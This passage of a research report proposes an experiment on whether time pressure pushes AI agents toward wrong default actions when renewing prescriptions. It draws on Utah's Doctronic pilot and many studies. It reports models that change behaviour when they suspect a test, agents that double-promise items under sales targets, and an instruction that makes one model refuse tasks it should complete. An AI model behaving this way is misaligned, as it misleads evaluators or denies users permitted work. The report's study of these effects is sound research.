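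The choice of target also affects whether a company benefits from approving doubtful requests or escalating them. Doctronic's benchmarks include its approval rate, which rises when the AI approves a doubtful request. But if a target for agreement with doctors counts only the prescriptions that the AI recommends, a company can improve its score by escalating every doubtful case. Doctronic scored 91% on that measure, but about 85% with escalations included. Both figures are below the 95% that Nolla must reach, though Nolla's task is different.

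### When the quick answer is no

In health insurance, rejecting a claim can be quicker than reviewing it. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes PXDX, a claims system at the American insurer Cigna. The investigation drew on company documents and interviews with former officials. PXDX compared the test or treatment on a claim with the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it acceptable. When the two did not match, the software flagged the claim, and a company doctor could reject it without opening the patient's file.

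Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim.

The software applied a fixed rule about which diagnoses justify which treatments. It was not a language model, and a backlog would not have changed its output. A mismatch could mean that the treatment was unnecessary, that the patient had an unusual reason for it, or that a clinic had entered the wrong code. The doctor's job was to tell these apart, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds without reading the file.

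The investigation is therefore evidence about hurried human reviewers and the workflow around them, not about AI under pressure. The doctors closed cases by refusing them because the system had made refusal the fastest option, which fits the workflow answer. The speed of the reviews doesn't show how many refusals were wrong, and the doctors saw claims that the software had already flagged as doubtful. Cigna replied that the system speeds up payment for routine claims. It also said that the system denies nobody care because the review happens after treatment, but patients could still be left with the bill.

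Doctors who review in a hurry could also start approving requests automatically. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that in ordinary primary care, a covering clinician often works through a queue of refill requests with only limited attention to each patient's recent results. The office uses this to argue that Doctronic should not have to meet a higher standard than many clinics do. But it also weakens the case for relying on doctors to catch the AI's mistakes, because a doctor with a long queue of AI recommendations may give each one just as little attention.

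A high rate of agreement does not show that reviewers checked the AI's recommendations, because reviewers who approved every one unread would agree 100% of the time. Doctronic's reviewers questioned 9% of the renewals and nearly a third of the escalations, so they did not approve everything unread. They may have been less thorough with the rest, and the published figures do not include how long they spent on each case.

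### Records that would show an effect of pressure

The most revealing figure from Cigna was the time its doctors spent per claim. A renewal system would similarly need to record how long its human reviewers spent per renewal, along with what the AI did and how busy the system was.

| Record for each request | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Time of arrival, and the number of requests then waiting for the AI and for a doctor | Measures the pressure |
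| Model version, instructions, effort setting and token budget | Separates a busy period from a change in the software |
| Questions the AI asked and records it opened | Shows which checks it skipped |
| Final outcome, including failed identity and label checks | Shows whether approvals, escalations or dead ends increased |
| How long the reviewer had the case open, and what they looked at | Separates the AI's haste from the doctor's |
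| Later test results, side effects and changes of treatment | Helps show whether the decision was sound |

The queue for doctors may matter more than the queue for the AI, because Doctronic cannot add reviewers as easily as it can run more copies of its software. If the AI escalated fewer cases when the doctors were overloaded, researchers could not identify the cause from records of the AI's queue alone.

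Some of these records may already exist. The agreement requires Doctronic to log every decision point and make the logs available for review. Its monthly reports to the state must also give the numbers of accepted and denied requests and how often doctors agreed with each kind of decision. The monthly totals would not be enough, since they combine busy hours with quiet ones.

The state would also need to know when Doctronic changed its prices, targets or approval threshold, and when the pilot changed stages. The move to the third stage will be especially informative, because an approval will then save a doctor's time and an escalation will not. But doctors will be checking far fewer renewals at that stage. If they review 5% of renewals and 9% of those should have been held, they would find fewer than five such cases in every 1,000 renewals.

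Later outcomes will be the hardest to collect. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic does not tell a patient's own doctor about a renewal and leaves that to the patient. The company does send the renewal to Surescripts, where the doctor's software may be able to find it. But a doctor waiting for an overdue kidney test might not know that the patient already has another three months of pills.

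## How an evaluation could detect the bias

To detect the bias, researchers would have to give one agent the same cases under more and less pressure, and count both its right and wrong default actions. The experiment proposed here uses prescription renewals, but a similar one could use scans, referrals or antibiotics.

### Matched requests

The researchers would write 300 pairs of renewal requests. The requests in each pair would differ in one fact, which makes renewal right in one and wrong in the other. For example, both might come from a patient on lisinopril whose kidney test is overdue in the clinic's own records. A second clinic has a result from last month, which is normal in one request and shows a potassium level of 6.2 mmol/L in the other. As with *AGENTABSTAIN*'s paired tasks, an agent could not do well by always renewing or always refusing.

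In half of the pairs, the deciding fact is already on the screen. In the other half, the agent has to look it up.

For each request, the agent can renew the prescription, hold it and book a blood test, ask the patient a question, or hand the request to a doctor. The agent acts in simulated software because what it does can differ from what it says it would do. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026), models decided whether a user's stored preferences applied to a request. When they also had to write the reply, they generally applied the preferences more often, both when they should have and when they should not have.

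### Pressure, scoring and the quick option

The experiment varies three things.

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Time pressure | None, described in the instructions, enforced by a token budget, or a scored queue |
| Scoring | The instructions say that a program will count closed requests, or that doctors will grade the decisions |
| Quick option | Renewing takes one step and holding takes six, or the reverse |

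Crossing the three factors gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 conditions. If the agent handled 600 requests twice in each condition, it would make 19,200 decisions. Roczniewska and colleagues used only 24 of 96 possible combinations in their Swedish experiment with written cases, but an agent can work through every combination in this evaluation.

The wording used to describe time pressure can affect what an agent does. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), agents negotiated under a time limit. Some were told the limit once, some saw a countdown in seconds, and some were reminded at every turn to act with urgency. The reminders led to the most agreements, even though they did not say how much time was left, and the single statement led to the fewest. The renewal experiment should therefore test a plain fact ("200 requests are waiting") separately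 from urgent language, and compare both with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. If only the urgent language changed the agent's decisions, the agent would be responding to tone rather than to a shortage of time.

An evaluation could create pressure by limiting each agent's tokens, but the limit should be set separately for each agent because the same budget can be tight for one model and generous for another. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of agents as coworkers in an organization, Astra 6.2 used an average of six reasoning tokens per run at low effort and passed about as often as Gemini 4 Carbon did with 41,299 at high effort. Researchers could first measure how many tokens each agent uses without pressure, then allow it half that many. The budget must still leave enough tokens to hold a request or hand it over, or the experiment would measure what the agent is able to do rather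 than what it chooses.

**A scored queue.** The agent works through 40 requests with one shared token budget and receives a score for the whole session. Unlike in the other conditions, tokens used on one patient are unavailable for the next, so skipping some checks may be sensible. The researchers should calculate which checks are worth the tokens under that budget, and report avoidable mistakes separately from those that would happen even under the best plan.

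In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable experiment on secondhand trading. They simulated a marketplace of 100 agents for 30 days, then ran identical copies of it for another week. In each copy, the model being tested controlled the same 20 agents, either with ordinary instructions or with added sales targets and deadlines. Across five models and three marketplaces, the targets and deadlines raised the number of agreed deals from 1,457 to 1,921. Every model also tried more often to promise one item to several buyers.

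This is evidence that pressure can increase both output and mistakes, but agents making 32% more deals would make more double promises even if they were no more careless about each deal. Matched requests avoid this problem because every condition has the same number of chances to make a mistake.

The scoring instructions show only how an agent responds to being told what counts. To test the effect of training on checkable results, researchers could take two copies of a small model with downloadable weights, train one with rewards for closing requests and the other with rewards for matching experts' decisions, and run both through the experiment.

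### What to count

The experiment has five main outcomes.

| Outcome | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Default rate where the default is wrong | Measures W, the error that the hypothesis predicts |
| Default rate where the default is right | Shows whether the agent also became worse at approving sound requests |
| Checks made before acting | Shows whether the agent skipped work or did it and ignored the result |
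| Questions asked | Shows whether the agent sought missing information |
| Escalations | Shows whether the agent passed work on, and whether it had reason to |

Researchers could count checks consistently by using the scheme from *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026), which sorts an agent's steps into eight kinds, including retrieving information and verifying results. The paper found that more reasoning effort changed the mix of steps as well as the amount of work. Agents could spend a smaller share of their reasoning on drawing conclusions and a larger share on retrieving and verifying, although this varied widely between tasks.

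*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that agents at higher effort often verified their own work more, sometimes redundantly, and could fail tasks that were solved at lower effort. The count should therefore include only checks whose result could change the decision. Researchers can easily identify these checks in the pairs, because they know which fact separates the two versions.

### Telling a lower threshold from worse judgment

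A rise in W can come from a lower decision threshold or from a weaker ability to tell the two kinds of request apart. Signal detection theory separates these causes. It assumes that each request gives the agent some evidence for the default, and that the agent takes the default when that evidence is above its threshold. Requests that deserve the default tend to give more evidence, but the two kinds overlap.

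Let H be the share of cases in which the agent takes the default where it is right, and F the share where it is wrong, which is the same as W. The function z turns each share into a distance on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The first number, d′, measures discrimination, or how well the agent tells the two groups apart. The second, c, measures where the agent sets its threshold. It is zero when the agent favors neither option and negative when it favors the default.

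Suppose an unhurried model takes the default in 90% of cases where the default is right and 20% of cases where it is wrong. Since z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.20) is −0.84, d′ is 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12, and c is −½ (1.28 − 0.84) = −0.22. The table compares this model with two ways W could rise from 20% to 35%.

| Model | Default where right | Default where wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
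| Hurried, lower threshold | 95% | 35% | 2.03 | −0.63 |
| Hurried, lost discrimination | 80% | 35% | 1.23 | −0.23 |

In the second row, both rates rise and d′ hardly changes, so the model mainly needs less evidence before it takes the default. In the third row, the model takes the default more often when the default is wrong and less often when it is right, so its judgment is worse but its threshold has not moved. Only the second row supports the hypothesis.

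Accuracy alone can hide such differences. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small models that were about equally accurate at deciding whether to use a tool (65% and 64%, giving equal weight to cases that needed the tool and cases that didn't). One rarely used the tool even when it should have, while the other used it in most cases, including many where it should not have.

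In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu and colleagues used the same method to compare successive models. Between DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro, discrimination barely changed (1.27 to 1.32), but the threshold moved significantly toward acting. They note that rewarding action in training would produce this pattern. A developer who tracked only completed tasks would have seen the newer model as an improvement.

An agent that skips looking up the potassium result cannot tell the two versions of the request apart, however good its judgment is. If the unhurried model above stopped looking in half of the cases and renewed all of those, its rates would become 95% and 60%. Discrimination would fall to 1.39 and c to −0.95, so the model would appear to have both a lower threshold and worse judgment. Half of the pairs therefore show the deciding fact on the screen. If pressure changes decisions only where the agent has to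 look something up, the problem is skipped checks. If it also changes decisions where the agent can see the bad result, the agent has become more willing to renew despite it.

The value of c also depends on how hard the cases are, so researchers cannot compare it between tests. Dong and colleagues avoid this problem by grading the evidence. In their questions, a tool moves a physical state, such as the dampness of a room, closer to normal or further from it by a known number of steps. The renewal cases could similarly use potassium results ranging from normal to dangerously high. If the renewal rate were plotted against potassium level, a lower threshold for renewing would shift the curve toward higher levels, while a loss of discrimination would flatten it.

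They also found that some models simply prefer to answer "No". When they reversed the question so that "No" meant acting, 4 of the 16 models lost most of their apparent caution. The renewal software should therefore vary the names and order of its options.

### How many cases it takes

Some differences between conditions will arise by chance. Researchers usually want an 80% probability of detecting a real effect (80% power) while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. To compare rates p and q in two separate groups of cases, each group needs about

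7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

| Wrong default actions, unhurried and hurried | Independent cases needed per group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 35% | 135 |
| 20% and 30% | 290 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 |
| 4.0% and 5.3% | 4,100 |

The effect in the last row is the same size as the increase in opioid prescribing over a doctor's day. An experiment with a few hundred cases would probably miss an effect that small, so finding no difference would rule out a large bias but not one as small as many of those found in doctors.

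These figures count only requests where the default is wrong. Each also needs its matched partner.

Running 58 cases five times each gives less information than running 290 different cases once. If an agent renews one patient's prescription wrongly, it will probably do so again when the case is rerun, because the same features of the case mislead it each time. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt each of 99 programming problems five times. On average, a model either passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

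The usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (R − 1)ρ, where R is the number of runs per case and ρ is the correlation between them. With the median correlation Zhou and colleagues found, 0.744, five runs of one case are equivalent to 1.26 independent runs, and the 290 runs would be equivalent to 73 separate cases. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) similarly found that ten ratings of one item by the same model were equivalent to between one and two independent ratings.

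A second run is still useful because it shows how often decisions change under identical conditions, which the single runs by Sheshanarayana and Magar could not. Lowering the agent's temperature, the setting that controls randomness in its output, would be a bad way to make it more consistent. Miller (2024) warns in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that this can change the agent's average behavior and even make the results less precise.

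Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question when both answer the same questions. The same method works for one model tested with and without pressure. If its decisions in the two conditions had a correlation of 0.5, running about 150 cases both ways would be enough to detect a rise from 20% to 30%, instead of 290 in each group.

Testing whether the effect depends on the workflow takes more cases. If pressure raised W from 20% to 30% when renewing is quick but had no effect when holding is quick, detecting that difference would take about 540 independent cases in each of four groups. Using the same cases in all four groups would roughly halve this number, which is why the proposal has 300 pairs.

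With 16 conditions, some comparison will probably look significant by chance. The researchers should name their main comparison in advance and correct the others for the number of tests. They should also say how far they intend to generalize their results. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the American standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. For example, testing an agent on 300 lisinopril requests could establish how it handles lisinopril but reveal little about how it handles requests for acne cream.

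### Experts who disagree

The design needs a right answer for each request, but doctors often disagree. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether AI replies to medical questions met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Differences in how strict they were explained very little of the variation in their judgments, so choosing the panel carefully would not solve the problem.

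Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. The researchers could reduce disagreement a little by giving the full record to the doctors who label the cases, even when the agent has to search for part of it. Three doctors could label each request and the majority would decide, as Gourabathina and colleagues did for triage. Requests that split the panel should stay in the experiment as a separate group, because they may need the most judgment.

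Random mistakes in the labels do limited damage. If 10% of the labels were wrong, the model whose W really rose from 20% to 35% would seem to go from 27% to 41%. Its errors would look more common than they are, but the measured rise would only shrink from 15 points to 14, because the same mistakes affect every condition.

An AI grader could not yet replace the panel. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), the best of eight models agreed with physicians' scores 84% of the time on cases about managing patients, while physicians agreed with each other 95% of the time. The models did better on some diagnostic tasks.

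### Models that recognize a test

An agent might check more carefully if it suspects someone is watching, or less carefully if it suspects the patients are not real. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that either reaction can invalidate a result. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

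Recognizing a test does not always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also treats detecting a test and acting on it as separate abilities.

The main danger in comparing conditions is that one looks more like a test than the others. An agent might find "200 requests are waiting, act now" suspicious and become unusually careful, which would hide the effect of pressure. The researchers should therefore compare how often the agent mentions a test across conditions, and compare those rates with the rate in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes the second comparison for a new model.

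The most realistic test would use real requests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. The new model showed signs of recognizing a test about as often as it did in real use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations.

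The simulation was weakest at reproducing software tools. One kind of misbehavior was 21 times as common in actual use as the simulation had predicted, mainly because the simulated environment did not match the real one. To replay a renewal, an evaluation would need the laboratory system to return exactly what it held that day, with the same delays and failures.

### Prompts that hint at the answer

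An instruction such as "make sure monitoring is up to date" reveals to the agent what the researchers are looking for. Small differences between the cases can too, for example if the dangerous requests have longer notes. *DiscernBench* used a model to look for wording that gave away the right answer, and removed the situations the model flagged. Dong and colleagues trained a simple program to guess the answers from the wording alone, and it did no better than chance on new situations with unfamiliar tools. The renewal experiment could use both methods, after hiding the deciding fact. It should also present the two versions of a request in separate sessions so that the agent cannot compare them.

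### Finding the effect in deployment logs

An experiment shows what an agent can do under pressure, while records of real use show whether this happens in practice. Researchers could adapt the within-doctor comparison that Neprash and colleagues used, with one fixed combination of model, instructions, tools and settings in place of one doctor. They would compare its decisions when the queue was long with its decisions when the queue was short, using a model such as

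chance of renewal = agent version + hour of the week + type of request + b × queue length.

Here b is the change in renewals for each extra request waiting. Evaluators would estimate b separately for requests that experts would renew and those they would hold, because the hypothesis is about the second group.

Queue length is a better measure of pressure than the number of tokens the agent spent, because difficult requests also take more tokens. If an agent makes more mistakes on requests where it spent more tokens, the requests may have been harder. Doctors also spend longer on difficult cases. In Neprash and colleagues' data, visits with five or more diagnoses lasted about nine minutes longer than visits with one.

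Busy periods may also bring different patients. An evaluation can check for this by looking at an agent that has no information about the queue and whose settings do not change with it. If that agent's renewals still rise when the queue is long, either the requests or something else in the system must have changed.

Assigning each new request to low or high effort at random removes this problem, because the two groups of patients are then alike on average. Low effort could harm patients, though. In *CoworkerBench*, moving from low to the highest effort raised Claude Opus 5.5's pass rate by 26 points. An operator should therefore run such a trial only while a doctor approves every prescription before it reaches the pharmacy.

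The logs do not contain the right answers, so doctors would have to review a random sample of all requests, including escalations and those that ended in a technical failure. To keep the review blind, the doctors should see the full record but not the agent's decision, its effort setting or the length of the queue.

In Utah's renewal pilot, reviewers would have held about 26% of the requests. At that rate, finding 290 such requests in each group would require reviewing about 1,100 per group, or 2,200 in total. The pilot's first two stages, in which doctors review every decision, cover 1,250 patients. Reviewing a larger share of the requests with overdue tests would reduce the number of reviews needed, as long as the researchers adjusted for this oversampling when calculating the overall rates.

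### Results that would favor each answer

Swapping which option is quick distinguishes a tendency to act from a preference for whatever is easy. If half of the requests deserve renewal, the unhurried model described earlier renews 55% of all requests. The table shows how that share might change under pressure. The numbers are again invented.

| Renewals when renewing is quick | Renewals when holding is quick | Answer it favors |
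|---|---|---|
| 55% → 65% | 55% → 65% | Yes: pressure favors acting |
| 55% → 65% | 55% → 45% | It depends: pressure favors the quick option |
| 55% → 55% | 55% → 55% | No: pressure makes no difference |
| 55% → 50% | 55% → 50% | No, if the agent asks or escalates more with good reason |

In the second row, the agent's default action changes from renewing to holding. A clinic that tested only its existing software, where renewing is quick, could not tell the first row from the second.

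The other conditions would show where the effect comes from. If the agent made more wrong renewals whenever a program counted closed requests, even with unlimited time, the cause would be checkability rather than speed. If only urgent language had an effect, the operator could delete that language. If the scored queue had an effect, the researchers could rerun the queue with a fresh copy of the agent and a separate budget for every request. If the "no" answer is right, the effect would then disappear, because patients would no longer compete for the same computation.

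### Testing remedies

The same cases can test remedies. A good remedy reduces the rise in wrong renewals under pressure without delaying many more correct renewals. Both need to be measured, because any instruction to be cautious would look successful if only wrong renewals were counted.

In *AGENTABSTAIN*, for example, Liu and colleagues added an instruction to verify that each request was clear, consistent and achievable and, if it was not, to refuse or ask.

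| Model and instructions | Correct when it should act | Correct when it should abstain | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, original | 92% | 44% | 1.49 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with the added instruction | 85% | 75% | 1.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, original | 76% | 79% | 1.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with the added instruction | 56% | 93% | 1.77 |

The instruction helped Gemini, which had acted too readily. Claude already abstained about as well as it acted, and the same instruction made it refuse many tasks it should have completed. An operator would therefore have to measure whether an agent tends to act or abstain too often before trying to correct that tendency.

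Another remedy is to give credit for justified waiting. In the scored queue, the agent would get as much credit for holding a request the experts would hold as for renewing one they would renew, and none for holding any other request. Comparing its behavior there with its behavior in a queue that rewards only closed requests would show whether the scoring had caused the haste.

An evaluation should give an agent credit for stopping only if the agent says what is missing. When Liu and colleagues recalculated their results to count silent stops as full successes, the share of pairs that Kimi K2.5 handled correctly rose from 34% to 58% without any change in its behavior.

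Operators could also train agents to weigh the expected cost of a mistake against the cost of escalating. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of this comparison, and it then made almost every decision correctly, including in a kind of task it had not trained on. But it relied on a reliability figure supplied with each case. Without that figure, it made one up and was right only about 84% of the time. Renewal requests come with no such figure, so the experiment would show whether the training still helps when the agent has to estimate its own chance of being wrong, and whether it still helps when the queue is long.
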